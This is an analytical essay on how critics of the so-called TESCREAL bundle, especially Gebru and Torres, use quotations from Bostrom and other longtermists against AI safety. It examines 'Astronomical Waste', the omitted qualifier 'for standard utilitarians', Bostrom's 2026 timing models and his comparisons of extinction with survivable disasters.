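# Quotations about cosmic futures in the TESCREAL critique of AI safety

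## What the critics claim and how a quotation can support it

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements and schools of thought that, according to the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, lie behind both the race to build such systems and much of the alarm about them. Gebru, Torres and the critics who follow them say that a hope of filling the universe with future people drives the work on AI risk. Much of their evidence consists of quotations from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000; and several philosophers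 of the Effective Altruism movement.

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to turn humans into posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond those of present humans, who might be minds running on computers. The Extropians, who were libertarians, formed the first organised transhumanist movement in the late 1980s. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring a sudden break in history. Cosmists, who follow a 2010 manifesto by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, expect our descendants to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve human reasoning, and has little to do with the older philosophical school of that name. Effective Altruists try to do the most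 good they can with limited resources, using evidence and explicit calculation. Longtermism, which developed among them, is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

### From longtermism to TESCREAL

Torres began with longtermism, the last of the seven ideologies. They had been a longtermist and had written a book defending the general idea before turning against it. In *Against longtermism* (2021), an essay published in Aeon under the name Phil Torres, they called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today", arguing that putting humanity's "potential" above everything else could raise the danger to people who actually exist.

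The companion essay, Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), is mostly about climate change. Torres opens with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and funder of existential risk research, who had told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. Torres attributes the remark to longtermism, because someone who weighs trillions of possible future lives will find a disaster that humanity survives comparatively small. Most of the quotations that critics now use against AI safety already appear in this essay, but there they support the charge that longtermism could excuse neglect or even atrocity. Torres brings up AI as the danger that longtermists rank above climate change.

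The acronym reached a wide audience in 2023 with Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, in which Torres says they coined it while writing a paper with Gebru. Torres argues there that "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want it built faster, share the same picture of the future, in which technology brings abundance, immortality and a civilisation among the stars. Torres grants that the profit motive matters too, but only as part of the explanation. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, also from 2023, adds that the 2021 worries about extreme measures in the name of the future were "no longer hypothetical".

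It is less clear how much a person must believe to count as a "TESCREAList". In Truthdig, Torres first applies the word to someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later to anyone with links to more than one of its parts. Under the looser definition, an Effective Altruist who is active on LessWrong would seem to qualify, whatever their views on colonising space. Ozy Brennan presses this objection in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asking whether the label is informative, given that a person can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

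Gebru and Torres's "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence" appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. One of the people who put the issue together recalled on Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that they had collected papers about power in AI that had not found a publisher, and that contributors had reviewed one another's work as part of the process.

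The paper's main subject is the companies. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) introduces the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* by asking how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do any intellectual task, became a dominant goal and what motivates the drive to build it. Gebru and Torres answer that the values behind much of this goal descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that its champions use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. They also make an engineering argument, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints with the abstract. Engineers can use standard methods to test a system with a specific application, but nobody can adequately test an undefined system like "AGI" for safety. This argument doesn't depend on any quotation about galaxies.

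Torres addresses safety more directly in Truthdig, writing that longtermists "pioneered the field of 'AI safety'" because a safe AGI would make the enormous future population much more likely to exist. In *TESCREAL*, a later entry for a reference work, Torres returns to the companies and writes that the AGI race began "to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". Other critics have since used the joint paper to criticize safety research itself. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) cites Gebru and Torres for the view that much of the AI safety movement's intellectual lineage goes back to first-wave eugenics, and concludes that the field's neglect of anti-Black racism is a feature of its roots and goals rather than an accident.

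### Three claims

This literature contains three separate claims about AI safety, and critics and defenders often talk past each other because they have different claims in mind.

The critics' historical claim is that cosmic hopes were present when AI safety began. The sentence about longtermists as pioneers makes this claim, and dated quotations from founders are the right evidence for it. It is the easiest of the three claims to establish, but by itself it does little to show that the field is unsound, since people can start a sound inquiry for odd reasons.

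Another claim is that these hopes motivate the people who do the work now. If true, this would matter even to a reader who cares only about the arguments, because much of the case for AI risk rests on judgements of probability that outsiders can't easily check, and someone hoping for a utopia may judge badly. But a founder's text is weak evidence about people who arrived twenty years later, and most current researchers arrived recently. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,290 given the totals for those years. In the critics' favour, Silva cites Ahmed and colleagues (2023), who describe AI safety as a close community with overlapping funders and shared commitments to long-term and catastrophic risk. A founder's outlook could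 well be passed on in such a community, but showing that it was would require evidence about the people themselves as well as old papers.

The third claim is a logical one, that the case for AI safety fails without the cosmic future. Critics seldom state it this directly. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a study of the quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", reports a similar argument, that the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It also reports the standard reply, that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever the merits of its proponents' other views. This reply addresses only the third claim, and does not show that the founders lacked cosmic hopes or that today's researchers lack them.

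Even critics who share the thesis don't apply it to every AI researcher. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic digest of the First Monday paper, notes that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies, and that the paper is about the people who set the goals and pay for the work.

### The ideas behind the quotations

The "cosmic endowment" is Bostrom's term for all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The large numbers in the quoted passages are estimates of how many lives it could support, and the largest assume digital minds.

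An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential, though the exact wording varies between texts. An AI that killed everyone would meet the first half of this definition, and a reader needs no view about space to see why that would be bad. The second half depends on what "potential" includes, and this is where critics find hopes for a cosmic future. Torres goes further in Truthdig, defining the whole term as any event that would keep us from creating a posthuman utopia. On that reading, everyone who says they work on existential risk is declaring support for utopia, including those who only want to keep people from dying.

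An article published by global dis:connect describes the strong version of longtermism, as defended by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They argue that in the most significant decisions facing people today, the best option is best because of its effects on the far future. One premise is that the expected number of future people is astronomically large even if humanity never leaves Earth and no computer is ever conscious. The article also identifies more basic assumptions, including that present suffering and supposed future wellbeing can be compared at all. Torres rejects strong longtermism but not concern for future generations. In Current Affairs, they write that people matter equally whenever they live, and that they oppose treating the creation of new people as morally equivalent to saving existing ones.

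That objection belongs to an old dispute in ethics. According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so adding happy people makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who exist or will exist anyway. Suppose everyone now alive has a good life, and afterwards either nobody else is born or a hundred billion happy people are. A total utilitarian thinks the second history is enormously better. Someone with a person-affecting view may think neither is better, because nobody in the first history has missed out on anything. On both views, it would be terrible if a machine killed the eight billion people alive today.

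It therefore helps to distinguish an argument for danger from an argument for priority. An argument for danger gives reasons to think that advanced AI may kill or disempower people. Its premises concern how capable the systems will become, what goals training gives them, and whether anyone could stop a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at practically all intellectual tasks. An argument for priority gives reasons to put that danger ahead of other problems, and some of its premises are moral. The size of the cosmic endowment can be a premise in an argument for priority, but it doesn't affect how likely an AI system is to kill anyone.

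The priority argument relies heavily on future lives for someone who thinks the danger from AI is remote, or that little can be done about it, and much less for someone who thinks the danger is large and reducible. If a measure lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by an amount *d*, the expected number of living people it saves is *d* × 8 billion. If *d* is one percentage point, that is 80 million people, without counting any future people. If *d* is one in a billion, it is eight people, and malaria nets look like a better use of the money. But if we also count 10^14 future lives, a figure that Greaves and MacAskill treat as low, the same one-in-a-billion reduction saves a further 100,000 lives in expectation. Bristow and colleagues likewise trace the wider dispute partly to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control.

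Two remarks in Silva show how easily concern about extinction can be confused with longtermism. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, when asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance, answered that once we are all extinct the other issues cease to matter. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, called the prospect of machines replacing us a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva presents both remarks as products of a total utilitarian calculus, but neither man mentions future people, and both rankings could rest on the deaths of people now living. A critic can still object to the rankings. Bristow and colleagues observe that researchers on the ethics side tend to give extra weight to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. That disagreement would remain even if everyone gave up longtermism.

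### The passages

Critics repeatedly use the same few passages. The table lists the best-known words from each and one text that uses the passage against longtermism or AI safety.

| Passage | Author and year | A critical text that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Past catastrophes as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" | Bostrom, 2002 | Current Affairs |
| Reducing existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four" | Bostrom, 2003 | Current Affairs |
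| "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind" | Bostrom, 2009 | Current Affairs |
| "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" | Bostrom, 2013 | Current Affairs |
| The value of cutting risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" | Bostrom, 2013 | Truthdig |
| 10^58 possible digital lives | Bostrom, 2014 | Truthdig |
| Saving a life in a rich country as "substantially more important" | Nick Beckstead, 2013 | Current Affairs |
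| Ignoring effects in the first "100 (or even 1,000) years" | Greaves and MacAskill, 2019 | Gebru and Torres's paper, according to Globaia |
| A tiny cut in extinction risk as equal to "a million lives saved" | Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 | Current Affairs |
| "still a chance of reaching the stars someday" | Yudkowsky, 2023 | Truthdig |

Bostrom wrote six of the ten quotations. Nearly all ten concern how to rank one cause against another, so they can be used to argue for giving one cause priority. Only Yudkowsky's is an answer to a question about AI.

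The First Monday paper quotes a wider range of people. By Globaia's account, Gebru and Torres quote the biologist Julian Huxley on humanity transcending itself, the inventor Ray Kurzweil on leaving our frail bodies behind, and Goertzel on "future magic", as well as Bostrom's 10^58. These quotations suit a thesis about the dream of building AGI, but Huxley and Kurzweil were not making a case for AI safety. A reader can learn more about safety researchers from another of the paper's quotations, in which the LessWrong team describe themselves as mainly motivated by trying to make the outcomes of powerful AI good, though they don't specify there what "good" includes.

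### Four questions to ask of a quotation

What a passage proves depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Is the quotation accurate in its context?
2. Does its author endorse what it states?
3. Is it typical of the author and of the field?
4. Does the case for AI safety need it?

A word-for-word quotation can still be inaccurate if the critic omits a condition the sentence depends on or attaches the wrong quantity to it. Torres pairs Bostrom's "one billionth of one billionth" sentence with 10^54 conscious beings in Current Affairs and with 10^52 digital lifetimes in Truthdig. Readers have to check the original to find out where the two figures come from.

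It is particularly hard to tell whether a philosopher endorses a conclusion, because philosophers spend much of their time working out what follows from theories they may not hold. A Kantian can truthfully write "A total utilitarian should do this" without agreeing that anyone should. But if an author derives the same conclusion in paper after paper and never says what is wrong with it, readers have some reason to think he endorses it. The surrounding pages and any later statements by the author usually help show whether he does.

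A quotation may be accurate and sincerely meant but reflect only one man's opinion in, for example, 2003. Readers can check whether it is typical of its author by looking at the rest of the text and the author's other books and papers. Checking whether it is typical of the field requires other evidence, such as surveys, funding records and the arguments researchers make to the public.

The last question concerns only the logical claim. A reader can test that claim by removing the passage, along with every premise about people who do not yet exist, and checking what remains of the argument that AI is dangerous and the argument that it should take priority. If the argument for danger never used those premises, removing them does not affect it. The argument for priority may then count eight billion people instead of astronomical numbers. Whether that is enough to put AI ahead of poverty or the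 climate will depend on how large the danger is and how much anyone can reduce it.

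## Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and the missing words "for standard utilitarians"

Bostrom carried out a version of this test himself in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the paper from which critics take the line about "priority number one, two, three and four". He works out what a total utilitarian should want for the future of the universe, then starts again from a person-affecting view and reaches a different conclusion. The paper contains no argument that AI is dangerous. Bostrom mentions computers as a place where future minds might live, and a technological "singularity" as something that might happen within the lifetimes of people now alive.

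### The lives lost by waiting

Bostrom opens by observing that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people with good lives, so from a utilitarian perspective every year before humanity colonises space means good lives that are never lived. To estimate the number of these lives, he assumes that the Virgo supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars.

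He then estimates how many people each star could support. For biological humans, he assumes ten billion around an average star, somewhat more than live on Earth today. For digital minds, he starts with an estimate that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could draw enough computing power from one star for 10^42 operations per second. He divides this by the processing power of a human brain, which he puts at 10^17 operations per second or less, to get 10^25 minds per star.

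| | Biological humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People per star at any one time | 10^10 | 10^25 |
| People in the supercluster at any one time | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10^13 | about 3 × 10^28 |

If a life lasts about a hundred years, one full population lives and dies in each century, so the figures per century equal the population figures. Dividing them by the roughly 3.2 billion seconds in a century gives the last row. Bostrom rounds the digital figure up to 10^29 and gives the biological one as "over" 10^13. The rounding doesn't affect his argument, which requires only that the numbers be huge.

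Given his subject, the estimate is fairly cautious. Bostrom declines to rely on a much higher figure, 10^46 lives per century, because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the wasted energy to use. He includes the biological figure so that the argument doesn't depend on digital minds. A critic who thinks computers can never be conscious therefore still has to deal with ten trillion lives per second. (The larger totals that critics quote, 10^54 and 10^58, come from his later work.)

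In Current Affairs, Torres constructs an example from the figure of 10^23 future humans. A longtermist can either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit ten billion of those future humans, a minute fraction of the total, and Torres says the longtermist must choose the ten billion. If anything, 10^23 is too low, since it is the population at one time, and there would be about 10^30 lives over a billion years. But the example also changes the moral question, because Torres's ten billion will exist and receive a benefit, whereas Bostrom is counting people who may never exist. Many, including Torres, would gladly help people who will exist but feel no duty to create more.

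### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom concludes that a small change in the probability of colonising space matters far more than a small change in the date. He estimates that bringing colonisation forward by a single second would add some 10^29 lives, and remarks that few other philanthropic causes could match that. But humanity might never colonise space at all, and that would lose far more lives than a delay would. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades.

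Bostrom doesn't write out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a civilisation among the stars would last *T* years and produce the same value, *v*, each year. A delay of *t* years loses *t* × *v*. A measure that raises the probability of reaching that future by *d* gains *d* × *T* × *v*. The measure is worth the delay whenever *t* is smaller than *d* × *T*. If *T* is a billion years and *d* is one percentage point, the longest acceptable delay is ten million years, which fits Bostrom's statement that a one-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

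The yearly value *v* cancels out of this comparison, so the result depends only on the length of the future, not on the number of stars, the number of people per star or the question of digital minds. The big population figures are needed to compare the cosmic future with everything else a philanthropist might fund. Bostrom's famous sentence relies on both comparisons. Hastening colonisation does more good than almost any ordinary cause, and making it safe does more good than hastening it, so safety comes before everything else.

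Bostrom adds that the loss from delay remains huge even for people who give somewhat less weight to goods further in the future. This is true only if the discount is tiny or eventually stops. At a constant rate of 1% a year, even an endless future counts for only as much as about a hundred undiscounted years, and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of about one year instead of ten million years.

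Critics have good reason to quote this part of the paper. In the abstract, Bostrom explains the safety of technological development as "the probability that colonization will eventually occur". By that standard, humanity would have failed if it lived happily on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable. This is good evidence for the historical claim, since a founder of the field values safety for the sake of a future in space.

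"Astronomical Waste" is poor evidence that hopes of colonising space lead people to build dangerous machines. In *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview with Esther Menhard, Torres says that a longtermist vision drives much of the research at OpenAI and DeepMind, because superintelligence is supposed to be the means of colonising space. Someone at either company may well think so. But a company that followed the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste" would accept a very long delay for a very small gain in safety, and no leading AI company behaves like that.

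### The cut words

The sentence that critics quote begins with the condition "For standard utilitarians", after which Bostrom writes that "priority number one, two, three and four should consequently be to reduce existential risk".

In Current Affairs, Torres leaves out the opening words, "for standard utilitarians", and introduces the rest as what follows within "Bostrom's longtermist framework". Torres uses an ellipsis for the missing "consequently" but not for the missing condition. Torres then adds, in their own words, that everything else is "smaller fish not worth frying".

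Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, objected in 2021 that Torres had cut a crucial qualifier. She wrote that Bostrom was exploring what follows from one ethical theory and is not even a consequentialist (someone who judges actions only by their results). In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprinted her whole reply with answers between the paragraphs, and complained that Balwit had a conflict of interest because she was defending her boss. That may be so, but the qualifier does appear in Bostrom's paper.

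Cutting "for standard utilitarians" changes the sentence from a claim about what utilitarians' own theory requires of them to a statement of Bostrom's ranking of the world's problems.

Balwit goes too far, though, in suggesting that Bostrom is only exploring. He also writes, with no condition attached, that "Utilitarians are not the only ones who should strongly oppose astronomical waste". He extends the argument to people who value meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, so long as they add up the good in different lives and don't count a life for less because it comes later or because many others are happy. He says that even a view that only partly meets these conditions may lead to a similar result. But he also gives a rival theory its own section, and he ends by saying that views which mix utilitarian and other elements might or might not lead to the same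 conclusions. He seems to think the argument should trouble a great many people, but the paper doesn't show that he accepts any of the theories in it.

Whether Bostrom is a consequentialist matters less than either side supposes, because the answer wouldn't settle what he thinks about priorities. Balwit cites some of his other papers to show that he isn't one. Torres can't find him saying so in those papers, and adds that someone can deny being a consequentialist and still be one. But even someone who rejects consequentialism can care a great deal about results, and could put existential risk first for that reason.

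#### The view and the man

Torres's main answer is that they were criticising the view Bostrom sets out, not Bostrom himself. This answer is fair, though limited. People can object to a theory even if nobody believes it, and this one has had consequences. Torres told Menhard that longtermism emerged in the early 2010s, when effective altruists read "Astronomical Waste" and decided that most of the people they could help live in the far future. Many of these readers accepted the condition themselves, so they didn't need to know whether Bostrom did.

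Balwit had also complained that Torres treats sentences from philosophy papers as direct advice about everyday actions or policy. Torres replies that people who study existential risk are trying to change the world as well as describe it, and that their ideas have reached some of its most powerful people, such as Elon Musk. Torres has the stronger argument, because Bostrom writes in his abstract that standard utilitarians "ought to focus all their efforts" on safety, which a standard utilitarian would struggle to read as a mere thought experiment.

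But if the target is the view and not Bostrom himself, the quotation is no longer good evidence of what he wants. This matters a great deal for the later charge against AI safety, which is about what motivates people, though it matters little for an essay against longtermism. Torres also doesn't keep to the distinction. Responding to another of Balwit's examples, they write that the "overall thrust of Bostrom's position is clear" once a reader takes all his claims together. That is a claim about Bostrom, and it needs evidence from the rest of his work.

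Torres also points out that the philosopher Peter Singer discusses Bostrom's "view" in the same way in *The Most Good You Can Do*. But in the passage Torres quotes, Singer first reports that Bostrom asks his readers to assume that the value of a life doesn't depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Singer criticises the conclusion only later. Torres could also have stated the assumption before criticising the conclusion, by keeping the words "for standard utilitarians".

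#### What carries the argument

Torres's other reply, about the missing words themselves, is that total utilitarianism "largely motivates" the argument about astronomical waste. Torres cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who told an Effective Altruism conference that the simplest argument for the long-term future is the one for a hedonistic total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Torres contrasts this with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Torres argues that, on this theory, the absence of people who never exist doesn't matter morally, because they can't reject anything.

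Torres also gives an example against adding up wellbeing in this way. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in exactly a thousand years. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born at that time. If only the total wellbeing in the universe matters, and both acts reduce it by the same amount, then they are equally bad. Most people would think Joey has done something monstrous and Suzy has perhaps done nothing wrong. The example is a strong objection to total utilitarianism, and Torres can make it without quoting anyone.

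Torres is nearly right about what the argument depends on. It needs the premise that the world is worse if happy people never come to exist. Total utilitarians accept that premise, but so do the other people to whom Bostrom extends his conclusion, so total utilitarianism is sufficient for the argument but not necessary. The reply is still awkward for Torres, because if the argument depends mainly on total utilitarianism, then "for standard utilitarians" is the most useful part of the sentence. Those words let a reader who rejects the theory see at once that the conclusion may not apply to them.

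### What the paper says about people now alive

Critics seldom quote the last section of "Astronomical Waste", where Bostrom supposes that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now and people who will come to exist. On that view, extinction is bad only because it makes past or present lives worse. Bostrom explains in a footnote why the calculation can mostly ignore even future people. Any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and so which people are born. Such an action makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off, because that person would not have existed under a different policy, so in practice only the effects on people alive today count.

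A person-affecting utilitarian's priorities depend on how long existing people can expect to live. If none of them will survive to enjoy the resources of space, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years of life. Bostrom considers this a large disaster, but "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be very important but would not dominate everything else, and people should put their efforts where they could do the most good. This passage comes one page after Bostrom's statement that "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians should be to reduce existential risk.

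Bostrom adds that some people now alive might live to benefit from colonisation, if a singularity came soon or if nanotechnology made it possible to halt and reverse ageing. He argues that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody should put the chance of this below about 1%. The benefit to each survivor might be enormous, because future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and perhaps billions of years of subjective life. Today, extra money does little for people who are already rich, and Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less. If a survivor gained one billion years, a 1% chance of surviving would be worth ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years a person would otherwise have.

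On these assumptions existential safety is again extremely valuable, but speed becomes valuable too. A total utilitarian doesn't mind who colonises the universe, but a person-affecting utilitarian wants the people alive today to be there. If they have 40 years left on average, roughly one in 40 dies each year, so a year's delay lowers each person's chance of reaching that future by about 2.5 percentage points. A measure that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about five months, compared with ten million years for the total utilitarian.

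Defenders sometimes say that existential risk matters even to people with no interest in the far future. The first half of this section supports them, though it ranks the risk equally with poverty. The second half gives the risk greater weight again, but only by relying on another extraordinary hope, that people now alive might live for a billion years. That hope is closer to the transhumanism in Torres's bundle than anything in the calculations about stars, and critics could emphasize it more than they do.

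### The 2026 paper on timing

Bostrom kept the idea in his later work. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's notes on his 2014 book about AI, records that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed", because advanced technology may save people who would otherwise die in the next century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops the idea into a series of mathematical models. He considers only the interests of existing people and sets aside possible future generations, digital minds with moral status and other matters that he calls "arcane" but thinks important.

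Bostrom thinks building AGI is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some opponents make, because about 170,000 people already die every day. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to one third.

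The 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that most people don't see it that way, and that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research makes the launch less dangerous.

His next model includes that option. Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, existing people should wait until the probability of disaster has fallen to just under 19%, because after that the yearly improvement no longer makes up for the people who die during the wait. This takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. Someone who followed the total utilitarian reasoning of 2003, with a billion-year future at stake and no other dangers during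 the wait, would wait about 160 years from the same 20%, until the risk was around one in a hundred million.

Further refinements change the launch date, but in most cases it stays nowhere near 160 years. In the basic model, people who care less about distant years should usually wait longer, and so should people who are averse to risking their lives. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the wait should be shorter. Giving extra weight to the worst off also favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, then in the model it is best never to launch.

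Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, when researchers can study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to his model, he finds that launching early if the tests go well and waiting if they don't is better than setting a fixed date. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret programmes or creating a permanent apparatus of control, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

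Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, reads the paper as a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and describes the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65. So a person can object to Bostrom's conclusion on behalf of people now alive, without appealing to future generations.

#### What the later paper shows about the earlier one

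In a preface to the online version of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had also planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective, which would count possible future people, but dropped this to keep the length down. He adds that anyone who wants to know the best timeline all things considered would have to take other important factors into account. The paper therefore does not prove that he has stopped caring about the cosmic future, or that he never cared much about it. It is also weak evidence of what moved him in 2003, because he wrote it 23 years later.

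It does give Balwit's reading some support. Bostrom has now followed one moral theory to a conclusion that favors extreme patience and another to one that favors considerable haste, and he can hardly endorse both as advice. In a footnote, he describes the 2003 paper as showing that very long delays "can theoretically be impersonally optimal" if they lower existential risk. That summary is much more guarded than the one in Current Affairs, although an author has reasons to be guarded when describing his own earlier work.

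The models are also relevant to the claim that the case for AI safety fails without the cosmic future. They show that a small improvement in safety can justify much less delay when only existing people count. Critics have a point here, because much of the 2003 paper's case for accepting very long delays depends on counting people who don't yet exist. The models don't add to the argument that AI is dangerous, because Bostrom assumes the probability of disaster, using values from 1% to 99%.

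The case for haste in the 2026 paper, however, rests largely on hopes for people already alive. With a starting risk of 20%, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eight months if superintelligence would add more than 1,300 years to people's lives, but nearly eleven years if it would add only 20. People who care only about those now alive therefore have more reason to wait if they expect less from superintelligence.

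## Bostrom's comparisons of extinction with wars and other disasters

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom weighs safety against speed. Critics also quote three passages in which he compares extinction with disasters that humanity survives, such as world wars, or compares preventing extinction with other causes a donor might support. Torres cites all three in Current Affairs as evidence that longtermism makes people indifferent to ordinary suffering.

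### "Mere ripples"

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is an endurable personal risk, while genocide is a local risk that is "terminal" for its victims. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom classes a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, and immediately adds that this doesn't make them acceptable. He calls both "extremely horrible" and notes that persecuted groups might not survive them.

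The famous line comes in the next section, where Bostrom explains why people are badly prepared for existential risks. He lists dangers that have shaped human instincts, from wild animals and car accidents to the two world wars, smallpox and AIDS. Such disasters have happened many times, he says, and societies have learned to manage them by trial and error. He then writes that they are tragic for "the people immediately affected", but that for humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In the next sentence he adds that they "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness" or decided the long-term fate of the species.

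Bostrom distinguishes between disasters that people can learn from and a disaster that would leave nobody to learn. This distinction doesn't depend on any view about future generations. He adds separately that the harm of an existential disaster is multiplied further "if we take into account the welfare of future generations".

His remark about total suffering is harder to defend. The Second World War caused immense suffering, which can look insignificant only as a share of a far larger total, such as all the suffering in history. Bostrom attributes the "priority number one" line to utilitarians, but not this remark. In a later popular article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he kept the comparison to ripples but left out the claim about total suffering. Critics quote the 2002 line about ripples accurately, and including the next sentence, which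 makes the claim about total suffering, makes Bostrom look worse.

The passage has nothing to do with AI. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom places "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a rough ranking of ways humanity might go extinct, behind nanotechnology weapons, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In one short paragraph, he argues that the builders of a superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to kill everyone, and that its intellectual advantage might give it the power to do so. This argument does not depend on his remark about ripples.

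### "A small misstep for mankind"

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) surveys four kinds of future: extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. (His shorter essay of the same title and year doesn't contain the disputed quotation.) The section on extinction gives two examples of catastrophes that would probably leave survivors, an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States and a pandemic that kills 95% of the world's people. In the sentence before the quotation, Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe differs from these in that "a comeback is impossible". He then writes that, from the perspective of humanity as a whole, a collapse of civilisation is a setback from which humanity might recover, and plays on Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon: "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

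Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit here, and quotes him at length in 2013. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. But he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the war that kills everybody ends human history.

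If only people now alive count, the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is far greater than the difference between that war and extinction. In a world of eight billion, the war kills 7.92 billion people, and extinction adds 80 million deaths. Only someone who gives great weight to people not yet born, or to humanity's survival for its own sake, could call such a war a small misstep.

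Balwit, the researcher who objected to the missing words "for standard utilitarians", also pointed out that Torres had stopped quoting Bostrom one sentence too early. In the next sentence, Bostrom says that the two kinds of catastrophe are qualitatively different, but that morally "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Balwit took this to mean that longtermists think extinction matters even more, without thinking that a survivable catastrophe matters any less.

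Torres answered that the notion of "unimaginably bad" does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's writing as a whole, and that his arguments rely heavily on terms like "existential risk" and "maxipok". Maxipok is a rule of thumb Bostrom proposed in 2002: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster.

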